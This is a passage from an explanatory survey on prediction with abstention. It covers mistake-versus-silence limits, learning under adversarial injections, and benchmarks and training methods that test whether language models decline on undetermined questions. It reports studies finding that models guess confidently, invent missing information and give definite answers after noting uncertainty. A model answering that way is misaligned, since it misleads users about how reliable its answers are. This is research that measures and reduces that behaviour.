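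SafePredict also uses only the base predictor's record, so it is as likely to refuse a doubtful 31 as a term on which every surviving rule agrees. In their experiments, Kocak and colleagues often reduced refusals by combining SafePredict with methods that use the base predictor's confidence in each prediction.

A system can meet a target error rate and still give answers that aren't worth giving. Suppose it is certain of the next term for 180 sequences and has a 2/3 chance of being right about each of 60 others. If it answers all 240, it makes about 20 errors, a rate of 8.3%, which meets a target of 10%. With a penalty of 9 for each error, however, the 60 doubtful answers reduce the expected total from 180 points to 40. A user who wants to avoid that loss has to apply the threshold to each answer separately, which again requires probabilities good enough to tell the doubtful cases from the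 certain ones.

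## How much silence it takes to avoid mistakes

The unanimity rule may have to stay silent very many times to avoid a single mistake. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives an extreme example. Exactly one of 2^n items is positive, and a learner has to say whether each item is positive as it comes up. A learner that may make one mistake can answer "no" until it gets the positive item wrong, and after that it knows the answer for every item. A learner that may make no mistakes has to stay silent on each new item until the positive one appears. In the worst case, it stays silent 2^n − 1 times, which is 1,048,575 times when n = 20.

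The hundred exception rules that made the unanimity rule decline a hundred times have the same structure. A system that always predicts the circle count makes at most one mistake, whichever of the 101 rules is true.

### Allowing a fixed number of mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm works for any number k of permitted mistakes. Suppose there are a million rules, each term is 0 or 1, and the system is permitted one mistake.

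1. For the next term, count the surviving rules that give 0 and those that give 1. Call the smaller group the minority.
2. If the minority has fewer than 1,000 rules, give the majority's answer. Otherwise return ⊥.
3. When the actual term arrives, delete every rule that gave something else.
4. After the one permitted mistake, follow the unanimity rule.

Each ⊥ deletes at least 1,000 rules, so at most 1,000 silences can occur before the mistake. The mistake deletes the majority and leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, so the unanimity rule then produces fewer than 1,000 further silences. The total is therefore at most 2,000. The threshold of 1,000, the square root of a million, balances the two stages, since lowering it would allow more silences before the mistake and raising it would allow more after.

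If there are |H| rules and k permitted mistakes, the threshold starts at |H|^(k/(k+1)), and the system recalculates it after each mistake. With two mistakes and a million rules, it starts at 10,000, which allows at most 100 silences. The first mistake leaves fewer than 10,000 rules and lowers the threshold to at most 100, which allows at most 100 more. The second leaves fewer than 100 rules for the unanimity rule. In general, the number of silences is at most

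(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1)).

If the system is allowed enough mistakes, it never needs to stay silent. It can always predict by a majority vote of the remaining rules, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If it starts with a million rules, it can make at most 19 mistakes before only one is left.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, prove a sharper limit, which covers mistakes and silences together. It is the largest number t for which

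C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,k+1) ≤ |H|.

For a million rules, the two limits are as follows.

| Mistakes allowed | Silences, by the simpler limit | Mistakes and silences together, by the sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 0 | 19 |

Allowing the first mistake reduces the number of silences by far the most. Both limits hold for every set of a million rules, and many sets need fewer silences. For rules of the form "1 up to some point, then 0", Zhang and Chaudhuri show that no deterministic method can improve on the sharper limit if an opponent chooses the order of the questions. Their algorithm works out how many mistakes and silences an opponent could still force after each possible output, and picks the output with the lowest number.

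Sayedi and colleagues connect their algorithm with a well-known puzzle, in which two identical eggs are used to find the highest floor of a 100-storey building from which an egg survives a drop. With only one egg, the safe method is to try every floor in turn. With two, the first egg can be dropped from floors 14, 27, 39 and so on, with each step one floor shorter than the last. Once it breaks, the second egg is dropped from the floors just skipped, one by one. This takes at most 14 drops. A drop that the egg survives corresponds to a ⊥, which eliminates a batch of candidates, and a break corresponds to a mistake, which leaves only a small batch. The last egg corresponds to the unanimity rule, so k mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs. If the threshold shrinks as the steps do, the limit for one mistake falls from 2,000 silences to about 1,414.

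The simpler limit still holds when terms can be any whole number, provided the "minority" includes every rule outside the largest group. The rules that correctly predict the next term can't outnumber the largest group, so a ⊥ still deletes at least as many rules as the minority contains. A wrong prediction still leaves at most the minority.

For the five-rule system, the threshold for one permitted mistake is √5, or about 2.2. The system predicts 8, 16 and 31 as the fourth, fifth and sixth terms, because at most one remaining rule gives a different term each time. For the seventh term, only the circle count and the sum of five are left, and the system uses either one. Whichever of the five rules is true, the system makes at most one mistake and never returns ⊥. The unanimity rule returns ⊥ up to four times.

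### What a mistake allowance gives up

If the true rule is in the set, a user can rely on every answer given under the unanimity rule. A system that is still allowed a mistake may be wrong whenever it answers while the fitting rules disagree. The limit on mistakes also covers the whole run, so it is little help to someone who needs only the sixth term. Allowing some mistakes suits a user who will use many terms and can recover from a few wrong ones.

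Such a user can choose how many mistakes to permit by comparing the harm of a mistake with the harm of a silence. If one mistake is as bad as 100 silences, permitting three mistakes is best, because the simpler limit then gives a worst-case total equivalent to about 426 silences, compared with 2,100 for one permitted mistake, 500 for two and 560 for five.

The algorithm also has to check every surviving rule for every question, which is slow for large sets of rules. Sayedi and colleagues avoid this for some sets by using the sets' structure. Suppose a person reacts to some of 20 ingredients, and a dish causes a reaction if it contains at least one of the harmful ones. There are 2^20 possible rules, just over a million, but the system only has to sort the ingredients into harmful, safe and unknown. A dish with a harmful ingredient causes a reaction, and one with only safe ingredients doesn't.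 If a dish has no ingredient known to be harmful, the system returns ⊥ when it has one unknown ingredient and predicts a reaction when it has two or more.

If a predicted reaction doesn't happen, at least two unknown ingredients are safe. A silence (⊥) settles one ingredient. So after M mistakes, the system can stay silent at most 20 − 2M times, and M is at most 10. Someone who served each ingredient separately could force a system that had to answer every time into 20 mistakes.

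For some rule sets, allowing one fewer mistake can raise the silence required from none to an unlimited amount. One example is sequences of 0s and 1s that contain at most three 1s. A system allowed three mistakes can predict 0 every time and never be silent, but one allowed only two has to be silent forever once it has made them on two 1s, because a third 1 might always come next. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that for sequences with at most l 1s, allowing fewer than l mistakes can force unlimited silence.

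They find the same jump when the true rule is missing but some rule in the set is wrong in at most l places. With fewer than l permitted mistakes, unlimited silence may be necessary even if the set contains a single rule. With l or more, mistakes and silences together number at most

e(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1−l)),

where e is about 2.718. For a million rules, one exception and three permitted mistakes, this comes to about 1,087. If there were no exceptions, the simpler limit would be about 126 silences. A designer who expects a few corrupted terms therefore has to accept at least as many mistakes, or else risk a system that stops answering.

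### When the correct answer becomes known

The algorithm for k mistakes deletes rules after every round, so it needs the correct answer every round. In a sequence, the next term arrives whether or not the system predicted it, but many other tasks don't reveal the correct answer every round.

A KWIK learner sees the correct answer only after it outputs ⊥. It loses nothing by this as long as it never makes a mistake, because it already knows that its other answers are correct. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, observes that ⊥ is then in effect a request for the answer, and that the same method appeared independently in active learning. If the learner can make mistakes, however, it may repeat them, because it gets no correction after a wrong answer.

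*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem using the example of a smart speaker. The speaker can answer a request with its own small model or send it to an accurate model on a distant server, which takes time and drains the battery. Sending a request counts as silence, and the speaker learns the correct answer only when it does so. The method sends some requests at random even when a surviving rule offers an answer. If it randomly sends one in 1,000 of a million disputed requests, it sends about 1,000. At that rate, a rule that gives wrong answers makes about 1,000 mistakes on average before a random check catches one.

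Checking twice as often halves those mistakes and doubles the silences. Over T requests, Gangrade and colleagues' method can limit mistakes to about T^μ and extra silences to about T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1, and they prove that no method achieves better powers of T. Extra silences are those beyond the number that the best mistake-free rule would produce. The limit on mistakes also grows with the number of rules, so a large set needs more checking.

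Gangrade and colleagues contrast this with work by Cortes and colleagues, in which the learner sees the correct answer only after making a prediction. A bank that turns down a loan, for instance, doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. In such a task, a learner using the unanimity rule returns ⊥ when its surviving rules disagree, so it learns nothing and still has the same disagreement when a similar case comes up. To learn, it would sometimes have to risk a prediction.

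A puzzle book without an answer key gives no feedback. A predictor that sees five terms but never the sixth can't delete rules after answering ⊥, so a limit on how often it stays silent over many terms is irrelevant.

### Random cases mixed with hostile ones

For many infinite rule sets, an opponent who chooses the questions can always find one that the earlier answers don't settle. Suppose that under each rule the answer is "yes" for numbers at or above some threshold between 0 and 1, and "no" for numbers below it. The opponent can always ask about a number between the largest known "no" and the smallest known "yes". A system that has to answer may be wrong every time, so the only way to rule out mistakes is to stay silent every time. Allowing a fixed number of mistakes, however large, still puts no limit on how often the system may have to stay silent.

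The task is easy if the numbers come at random from one source, because the gap then shrinks quickly. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a mixture of the two situations. Its example is a doctor who should be able to diagnose ordinary patients but can decline to diagnose one with unusual symptoms. In each round, an opponent either lets a random case through or injects one of its own. The learner answers yes, no or ⊥ (declining to predict), then sees the correct answer, which follows the same true rule for both kinds of case. It never finds out which cases were random. It is penalized for every mistake, but for declining only when the case was random.

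The unanimity rule works well for the threshold rules. It makes no mistakes, and injected cases can only narrow the gap in which it stays silent. A random case can fall into the gap only if it is closer to t than every earlier random case on the same side. Each of n random cases is equally likely to have arrived last, so the chance that the latest one is the closest to t on its side is at most 2/n. Adding these chances over T rounds gives at most about 2 ln T charged silences on average, or fewer than 30 in a million rounds, however many cases the opponent injects.

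The unanimity rule stays silent too often if the true rule gives "yes" within two separate intervals and numbers rarely fall in the second. Almost any new number might lie in the undiscovered interval, so the unanimity rule returns ⊥ nearly everywhere. Goel and colleagues suggest a method that answers more often. It compares the nearest known number on each side, gives their shared answer if they agree, and otherwise returns ⊥. Each mistake reveals a new interval, so there are at most two mistakes, and the number of charged silences again grows only with the logarithm of T.

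### When the learner knows the source

Goel and colleagues extend this idea to any rule set with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible combination of answers. The threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

Their algorithm assumes that the learner knows how likely each random case is. It measures uncertainty by the probability that the surviving rules can produce every possible combination of answers on a few random cases. For a new case, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain after a "yes" and after a "no". If both would leave most of it, the learner returns ⊥. Otherwise it gives the answer that would leave more, so that a mistake removes a large share of the uncertainty. This resembles the algorithm for k mistakes, with a probability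 in place of the number of rules. For VC dimension d, it makes on average at most about d² ln T mistakes and 6d charged silences. The same limits hold if the learner isn't told the correct answer after staying silent, because the analysis relies only on what the learner gains from mistakes.

In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of mistakes to the order of d ln T by combining handfuls of every size in one measure. For d = 1 and a million rounds, their method makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, at most two charged silences.

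### When the learner doesn't know the source

The learner usually doesn't know how likely each case is, and it can't estimate this from past cases because it doesn't know which of them were random. In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) address this with an algorithm called AbstainBoost, which sets up a separate learner for every small selection of rounds. Each learner treats its selection as a sample of the random cases. Most selections contain injected cases, but if there are enough random cases, at least one selection contains only random ones, and its learner performs well.

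AbstainBoost then has to use the good learner's answers without being told which learner that is. It follows the majority if enough learners answer, and otherwise returns ⊥. It ignores each learner's early answers, because a learner that has answered many times with only a few mistakes must be right most of the time. Apart from smaller factors, it makes T^(3α) mistakes and T^(1−α) charged silences, for any α from 0 to 1/3. This holds for every set with a finite VC dimension if the opponent fixes its injections in advance. With α = 1/4, both are T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds. The algorithm needs far too many learners to be run as it stands.

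Part of this cost is unavoidable. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that a learner who doesn't know the source may have to make mistakes or charged silences numbering on the order of √T, even if the VC dimension is 1. Their example for a million rounds works roughly as follows:

1. A tree has 1,000 levels, and each branching point leads to 1,000 others. A hidden path runs from the root to the bottom, and the learner has to say whether a given point is on it.
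2. The rounds form 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the cases are random choices among the 1,000 points just below the latest point on the path.
3. One block, picked at random, contains the genuine random cases. The opponent injects all the others, but they look exactly the same.
4. Silence therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting against the learner. Until the next point on the path has come up, answering "no" has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and "yes" is much worse.

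In more than a third of the blocks, that next point never comes up, so the learner faces this choice in a large share of the million rounds. Whatever it does, the expected total is at least in the hundreds. Knowing the source would help because the learner could then tell which block was genuine and stay silent in all the others without penalty.

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap between this result and AbstainBoost for injections fixed in advance. Their method uses the whole history instead of guessing which cases were random. It finds sets of past cases whose answers the rest of the history leaves completely open, and adds up a weight for each set. The learner answers only if a mistake would cut this total by at least a quarter. New cases can raise the total, but only slowly, which limits how often mistakes can happen.

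Balancing the two kinds of error gives a total on the order of √(dT), and there is a proof that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the formula allows up to about 6,900 mistakes, compared with 48 for a learner that knows the source. These are worst-case limits, so an ordinary run may have far fewer mistakes.

### Dropping the true rule

All these results for mixed cases assume that one rule in the set gives every correct answer. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops this assumption and lets the opponent choose any answers. It counts only the mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule in hindsight.

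Montasser's method uses *brackets*, which are pairs of rules with the candidate rule between them. For a threshold between 0.30 and 0.31, the bracket could consist of "yes from 0.30" and "yes from 0.31". An expert based on this bracket answers when the two rules agree and returns ⊥ for the numbers between 0.30 and 0.31. It makes a mistake only when the candidate rule would too. The learner divides the rounds into blocks and builds new brackets from the whole history at the start of each block. It follows an expert chosen at random by weight, and an expert loses weight whenever it answers wrongly.

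Ignoring smaller factors, both the excess mistakes and the silences that count against the learner can be kept to T^(2/3) over T rounds, or about 10,000 in a million. If a true rule exists, a different setting lowers both to √T. These rates also hold against an opponent who reacts to the learner's answers. They require a rule set that a manageable number of brackets can cover, which is possible for thresholds, straight-line boundaries and some neural networks, but not for every set with a finite VC dimension.

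### Which assumptions hold for sequences

The limits for finite rule sets also apply to sequences. They hold for questions in any order, including positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. They require every answer to be revealed, and a sequence reveals every term. No position has to repeat, because each rule already gives a term for every position. As with the unanimity rule, the assumption to check is that the set contains the true rule or one with few exceptions.

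The results for random cases mostly don't carry over to a single sequence, where each new term has a longer history than any before it. For example, the rules "0 up to position t, then 1 forever" are thresholds again, but each new position now lies beyond all the earlier ones. The unanimity rule therefore returns ⊥ until the first 1 arrives, which is about a million times if t is a million. If the same million positions came in random order, it would return ⊥ fewer than 30 times on average. When the terms come in order, predicting 0 until the first 1 appears works much better, with one mistake and no silences.

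Blanchard and colleagues point out that when the learner doesn't know the source and the opponent fixes its injections in advance, their proofs assume only that the ordinary cases arrive in random order. The opponent may even choose those cases. This could apply to someone who looks up entries of a finished table in random order, but not to someone waiting for the next term.

The model fits a service that receives many separate lists from one source, mixed with some strange ones, better than it fits a single sequence. Each list is then one case, and the service must decide whether its usual prediction for that list is correct, so that it can pass the prediction on or withhold it. No simple rule is likely to decide this correctly for every list, so Montasser's version is the most relevant, provided that the service later learns the next term of each list.

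## Testing whether a system declines when it should

A test for a predictor that can return ⊥ needs lists where the rules that fit agree on the next term, lists where they disagree, and lists that no rule fits. The predictor should give a term only when the fitting rules agree. Otherwise it should return ⊥ and correctly report whether the rules disagree or none fits. For example, of the five rules used earlier, only the lazy caterer rule fits 1, 2, 4, 7, so the predictor should return 11.

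The right response depends on the rule set, so a test has to state one. For example, a sequence in *Where Induction Runs Out* (Ganeshan, 2026) repeats the block 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, so it alternates for seven terms and breaks the pattern at the eighth. If each rule is a repeating block of numbers, the right response after seven terms depends on the maximum block length the rule set allows.

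| Terms shown | Blocks of at most 6 terms | Blocks of at most 7 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | survivors agree on 1 | survivors disagree (0 or 1) |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | no rule fits | survivors agree on 1 |

After seven terms, a system limited to blocks of six should answer 1. The eighth term is 0, so that answer is wrong even though the system has applied its rules correctly. A system can also be right by luck, as it may be if it answers 31 after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. A test should therefore record separately whether an answer was correct and whether the terms shown justified it.

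*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) introduced a dataset close to this design. Under a stated family of rules, 140 of its sequences have one valid continuation and 57 have several. The dataset has no set of sequences that fit no rule, and it was built to test whether models answer ambiguous questions consistently, not whether they decline.

A test designer can label each list by running every rule on it. The unanimity rule works the same way, so testing a rule-based system mostly catches programming errors and searches that ran out of time. The test is more informative about systems that don't store their rules explicitly, such as language models.

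### Measuring errors and silence

Four measures are useful:

- *Coverage* is the share of lists for which the system names a term.
- The *error rate among answers* is the share of those terms that are wrong.
- *Needless silence* is the share of determined lists on which the system returns ⊥.
- *Unwarranted answers* are the share of all other lists on which it names a term.

A system that always answers has no needless silence, and one that never answers gives no unwarranted answers, so neither measure is enough alone.

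Suppose two systems take a test with 60 determined lists, 20 lists on which the rules disagree, and 20 lists that no rule fits. The last three rows show their scores under the earlier scoring method with different error penalties.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct terms | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong terms | 50 | 5 |
| Silences | 0 | 45 |
| Coverage | 100% | 55% |
| Error rate among answers | 50% | 9% |
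| Needless silence | 0 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Unwarranted answers | 40 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Score, penalty 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Score, penalty 1 | 0 | 45 |
| Score, penalty 3 | −100 | 35 |

Accuracy is the share of all lists that a system continues correctly, and it is 50% for both A and B. With one more lucky guess, A would lead on accuracy but still trail B by 43 points at a penalty of 1. B's score falls to zero at a penalty of 10, and at any higher penalty a system that never answered would outscore both.

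*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. It reports that o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines and makes far fewer errors.

Some tests report *precision* (the share of silences that were justified) instead of needless silence. Precision depends on the mix of determined and undetermined lists in the test. System B was right to be silent 36 times out of 45, a precision of 80%. If the test had 600 determined lists instead of 60, the same behaviour would produce 90 needless silences instead of 9, and precision would fall to 29%.

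### The risk–coverage curve

If a system gives a confidence for each answer, the user can decide how many answers to accept. A *risk–coverage curve* shows the error rate among the accepted answers at each level of coverage, which is the fraction of answers accepted. Each point on the curve comes from accepting one more answer, in order from most to least confident.

Suppose a system gives ten answers, and we rank them by its confidence, highest first. The first five are correct, the sixth is wrong, the seventh and eighth are correct, and the last two are wrong.

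| Answers accepted | Coverage | Error rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 60% | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 12.5% | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 4 | −2 |

The best number of answers to accept is eight with a penalty of 1 and only five with a penalty of 3. If the confidences carried no information, accepting fewer answers would not make the rest more reliable, and the curve would on average be flat at 30%. A system that follows the unanimity rule gives no confidences to sort by, so it has a single point instead of a curve.

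*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined whether hedges in language models' answers distinguish wrong answers from correct ones, using questions that were not about number sequences. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers without one 40.2%, so a hedge is some evidence of an error. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. If you pick one wrong and one correct answer at random and guess that the hedged one is wrong, you will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This counts pairs where both answers or neither had a hedge as half right.

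### Why language models are a hard case

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. After "1, 2, 4, 8, 16," it might give 32 a high probability and 31 a low one. The model has no built-in output for declining (⊥). "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and the model writes it only if training has made that string likely in that context. A model can divide its probability evenly between 31 and 32 and still print one of them with no sign of doubt.

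The way a model's probability is split among tokens is also a poor guide to whether the rules disagree. If the model writes numbers one digit at a time, "3" can get nearly all the probability even when one rule gives 31 and another gives 32. Probability can also be split between "32" and "thirty-two", which are the same answer. A split between two different numbers may come from randomness in the sequence rather than uncertainty about the rule.

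When a model is built purely for prediction, its forecast may not reveal whether a sequence is random or follows a rule the model has failed to find. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model only on artificial sequences, each from a freshly generated random process. They then gave it sequences of 0s and 1s that follow exact rules, including the binary digits of π. After a million terms, its log loss was 0.04 bits per term on the Rudin–Shapiro sequence and 0.28 on a sequence that marks which numbers are prime. On π it stayed at 1.00, the same as for coin tosses.

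This model could never output that no rule fits, because the processes that generated its training data include random noise, which gives every finite sequence some probability of appearing. No finite list of terms can rule out all of those processes, just as none can rule out all polynomials.

### Tests on number sequences

Ganeshan tested three language models on 60 sequences from the OEIS. A reference program sorted the sequences into three groups by searching for recurrences of order up to 6 with polynomial multipliers of degree up to 4. In the first group, the program found a recurrence and never had to replace it. In the second, later terms contradicted the recurrence it had found, and it then found a different one. In the third, a recurrence fitted some early terms, but none fitted the whole list of at least 40 terms.

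Sequences that fit a rule early on but later break it are common, and they suit this test because a system may predict from the early rule when it should decline. Ganeshan examined 1,887 OEIS sequences that fitted a recurrence early on but none after 30 terms. Given every available term, the program found a recurrence for only 29. Another 1,698 had at least 40 terms and still fitted none, and the other 160 were too short to tell.

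Each model was given 20 terms and asked to predict the next three, give a formula or say it had found none, rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and say whether it recognised the sequence. Ganeshan counted an error as confident if the confidence rating was 4 or 5.

| Model | Reported no formula, where no recurrence fits | Confident errors, where no recurrence fits | Confident errors, where one recurrence fits throughout |
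|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 of 17 | 2 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| GPT-4o | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 13 of 20 |

Ganeshan had expected the models to make most of their confident errors where no recurrence fits, but all three made more of them on the easier group. Ganeshan attributes this to memory. On the easier group, Llama correctly continued five of the six sequences it claimed to recognise and none of the other 14. But memory explains Llama's correct answers better than its confident errors, because at least 12 of its 13 confident errors in that group were on sequences it hadn't claimed to recognise. GPT-4o did about equally well whether or not it recognised the sequence.

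The test also differs from the one described above because models could decline to give a formula but were asked for three more terms of every sequence. A sequence without a recurrence can still follow a rule, as the primes do. The test used about 20 sequences per group and models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. A new test could avoid the problem of memory by generating fresh sequences with unusual coefficients.

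*IntSeqBERT* (2026) describes a specialised model that predicts the next term's size, sign and remainders after division by various numbers, then searches for whole numbers that match. In a test on the last terms of 10,000 OEIS sequences, the largest version named the correct term 19.09% of the time, against 2.59% for a standard model that always answers. The search found no candidate in 13.4% of cases, which the scoring counted as misses. About 22% of the terms it did name were correct. A missing answer shows only that the search found nothing within its range.

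### Questions without a definite answer

Most evidence on whether language models decline comes from questions in ordinary language. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions in total. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. For instance, nobody can work out a dog's dose from a figure per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The benchmark also includes ordinary maths problems with everything before the final question deleted. These resemble a sequence whose fitting rules disagree, since many answers fit what remains. None of the datasets tests number sequences.

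The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declined to answer. Across 20 models, the results ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on a dataset of medical questions. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less on average than the versions without it. These two models often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after writing in their reasoning that they were unsure.

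Models declined more often when given a carefully written instruction, so part of the problem is that they don't decline by default. Kirichenko and colleagues scored leniently, counting caveats and partial answers as declining, so "32, but other continuations are possible" could pass. They used another language model to judge the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now well behind the best.

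*Wrong with Confidence* found a similar problem more recently. Some of its questions left out what they referred to, and the models attempted an answer 471 times. Only 27 of those attempts included the assumed reading or a note that context was missing. The equivalent problem for a sequence is answering "32" without adding "if the rule is doubling".

### Finding the rules that disagree

A language model can't notice that the fitting rules disagree unless it thinks of more than one. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can list every explanation that fits some observations. It uses three kinds of puzzle for which a program can list all the valid answers. In one, the model sees a structure of blocks from above and has to propose what it looks like in three dimensions, with no floating blocks. If two squares are occupied and stacks can be up to three blocks high,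 nine structures fit.

In most of the experiments, a model makes as many proposals as there are valid answers. *Validity* is the share of proposals that fit, *uniqueness* is the share that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and *recovery* is the share of all valid answers that the model finds. If eight of nine proposals fit but include only three different structures, validity is 89% and recovery is 33%.

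Chen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Validity often stayed high as the number of valid answers grew, while uniqueness and recovery fell. They explain this with a simple limit. If a model puts a share α of its probability on K favourite answers, then N independent proposals contain on average at most

K + N(1 − α)

different valid answers. With 95% of the probability on five favourites, 100 proposals find at most ten on average, even if 100 answers are valid.

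Checking whether a model repeats its answer can miss a second rule that fits the sequence. For example, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if the rule is doubling, but with 31 if the terms count the maximum number of regions formed by joining points on a circle. Suppose a model answers 32 in 95% of attempts and 31 in the other 5%. Ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of including 31 at least once. In the other 60% of cases, all ten answers would be 32, and the agreement would look like certainty. It is better to ask the model for a list of different rules, or to run a separate program over a stated rule set.

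A test of rule-finding should also score whether a rule fits separately from whether it is the simplest. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, used logic puzzles about invented categories. One score counted any set of hypotheses that explained all the observations, and another required the simplest set. Models often found a set that explained the observations but wasn't the simplest. If a sequence test accepts only the setter's rule, and that rule is doubling, it would mark 31 wrong after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, even though the maximum number of regions made by joining points on a circle fits every term shown and gives 31 next.

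### Does ordinary grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of scoring tests rewards guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten widely used tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for declining. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so they favour models that guess.

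The paper also traces some errors to initial training, which teaches a model to imitate text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays. This result concerns arbitrary facts, so it doesn't apply to a sequence whose next term a model can calculate. The paper's argument about grading is still relevant to sequences, because a test can count a missing answer as wrong, as the IntSeqBERT test did.

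*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proposes stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can determine when a guess is worthwhile. Its 2026 experiment tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, the safeguard lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. At a penalty of 1, however, it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

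When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score, even at a penalty of zero. But at zero, the researchers had changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The improvement at zero is therefore not evidence about the effect of declining. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

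One objection is that grading can't be the whole cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some errors, which grading then amplifies. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. That is correct, since a program that answers only from a fixed list of correct facts, and otherwise says "I don't know", makes no errors. But such a program answers few questions, and a model that attempts more has to recognise which of its answers are doubtful.

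Another objection is that stating a penalty may not change what models do. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models maths, medical and science questions with penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong scores −910, while one that declines all 100 scores 0. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, found that their four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose. The two studies used different models and questions, and ignorance of SimpleQA's obscure facts may be easier to notice than a mistake in a calculation. Neither result refutes the claim that grading during development encourages guessing, since both studies tested models after training.

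Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error doesn't cover questions whose meaning depends on context missing from the prompt. For sequences, this is the most important gap. If the prompt gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the missing context is the rule the setter had in mind. A penalty for errors discourages a guess only if the model treats rules other than doubling as possible.

### Training a model to decline

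Mohamadi and colleagues propose applying the error penalty during training, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. Many developers train models on problems whose answers a program can check, usually with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforced Hesitation also subtracts the error penalty for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still earns 0.

A small model was first trained on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, it almost never declined and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

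They also trained a larger model on hard problems from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The table gives the results per 100 problems, with a penalty of 1 or 10 applied in the last two columns.

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Silent | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | about 6 | 81 | 25 |
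| 10 | about 63 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60 | 35 |

The penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors, along with one correct answer in 100. The penalty of 10 removed about half of the remaining errors, but also about 25 more correct answers in 100. The version with the penalty of 10 is the best of the three for a user with a penalty of 10 and the worst for a user with a penalty of 1. Mohamadi and colleagues also tried training a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, but it responded only weakly.

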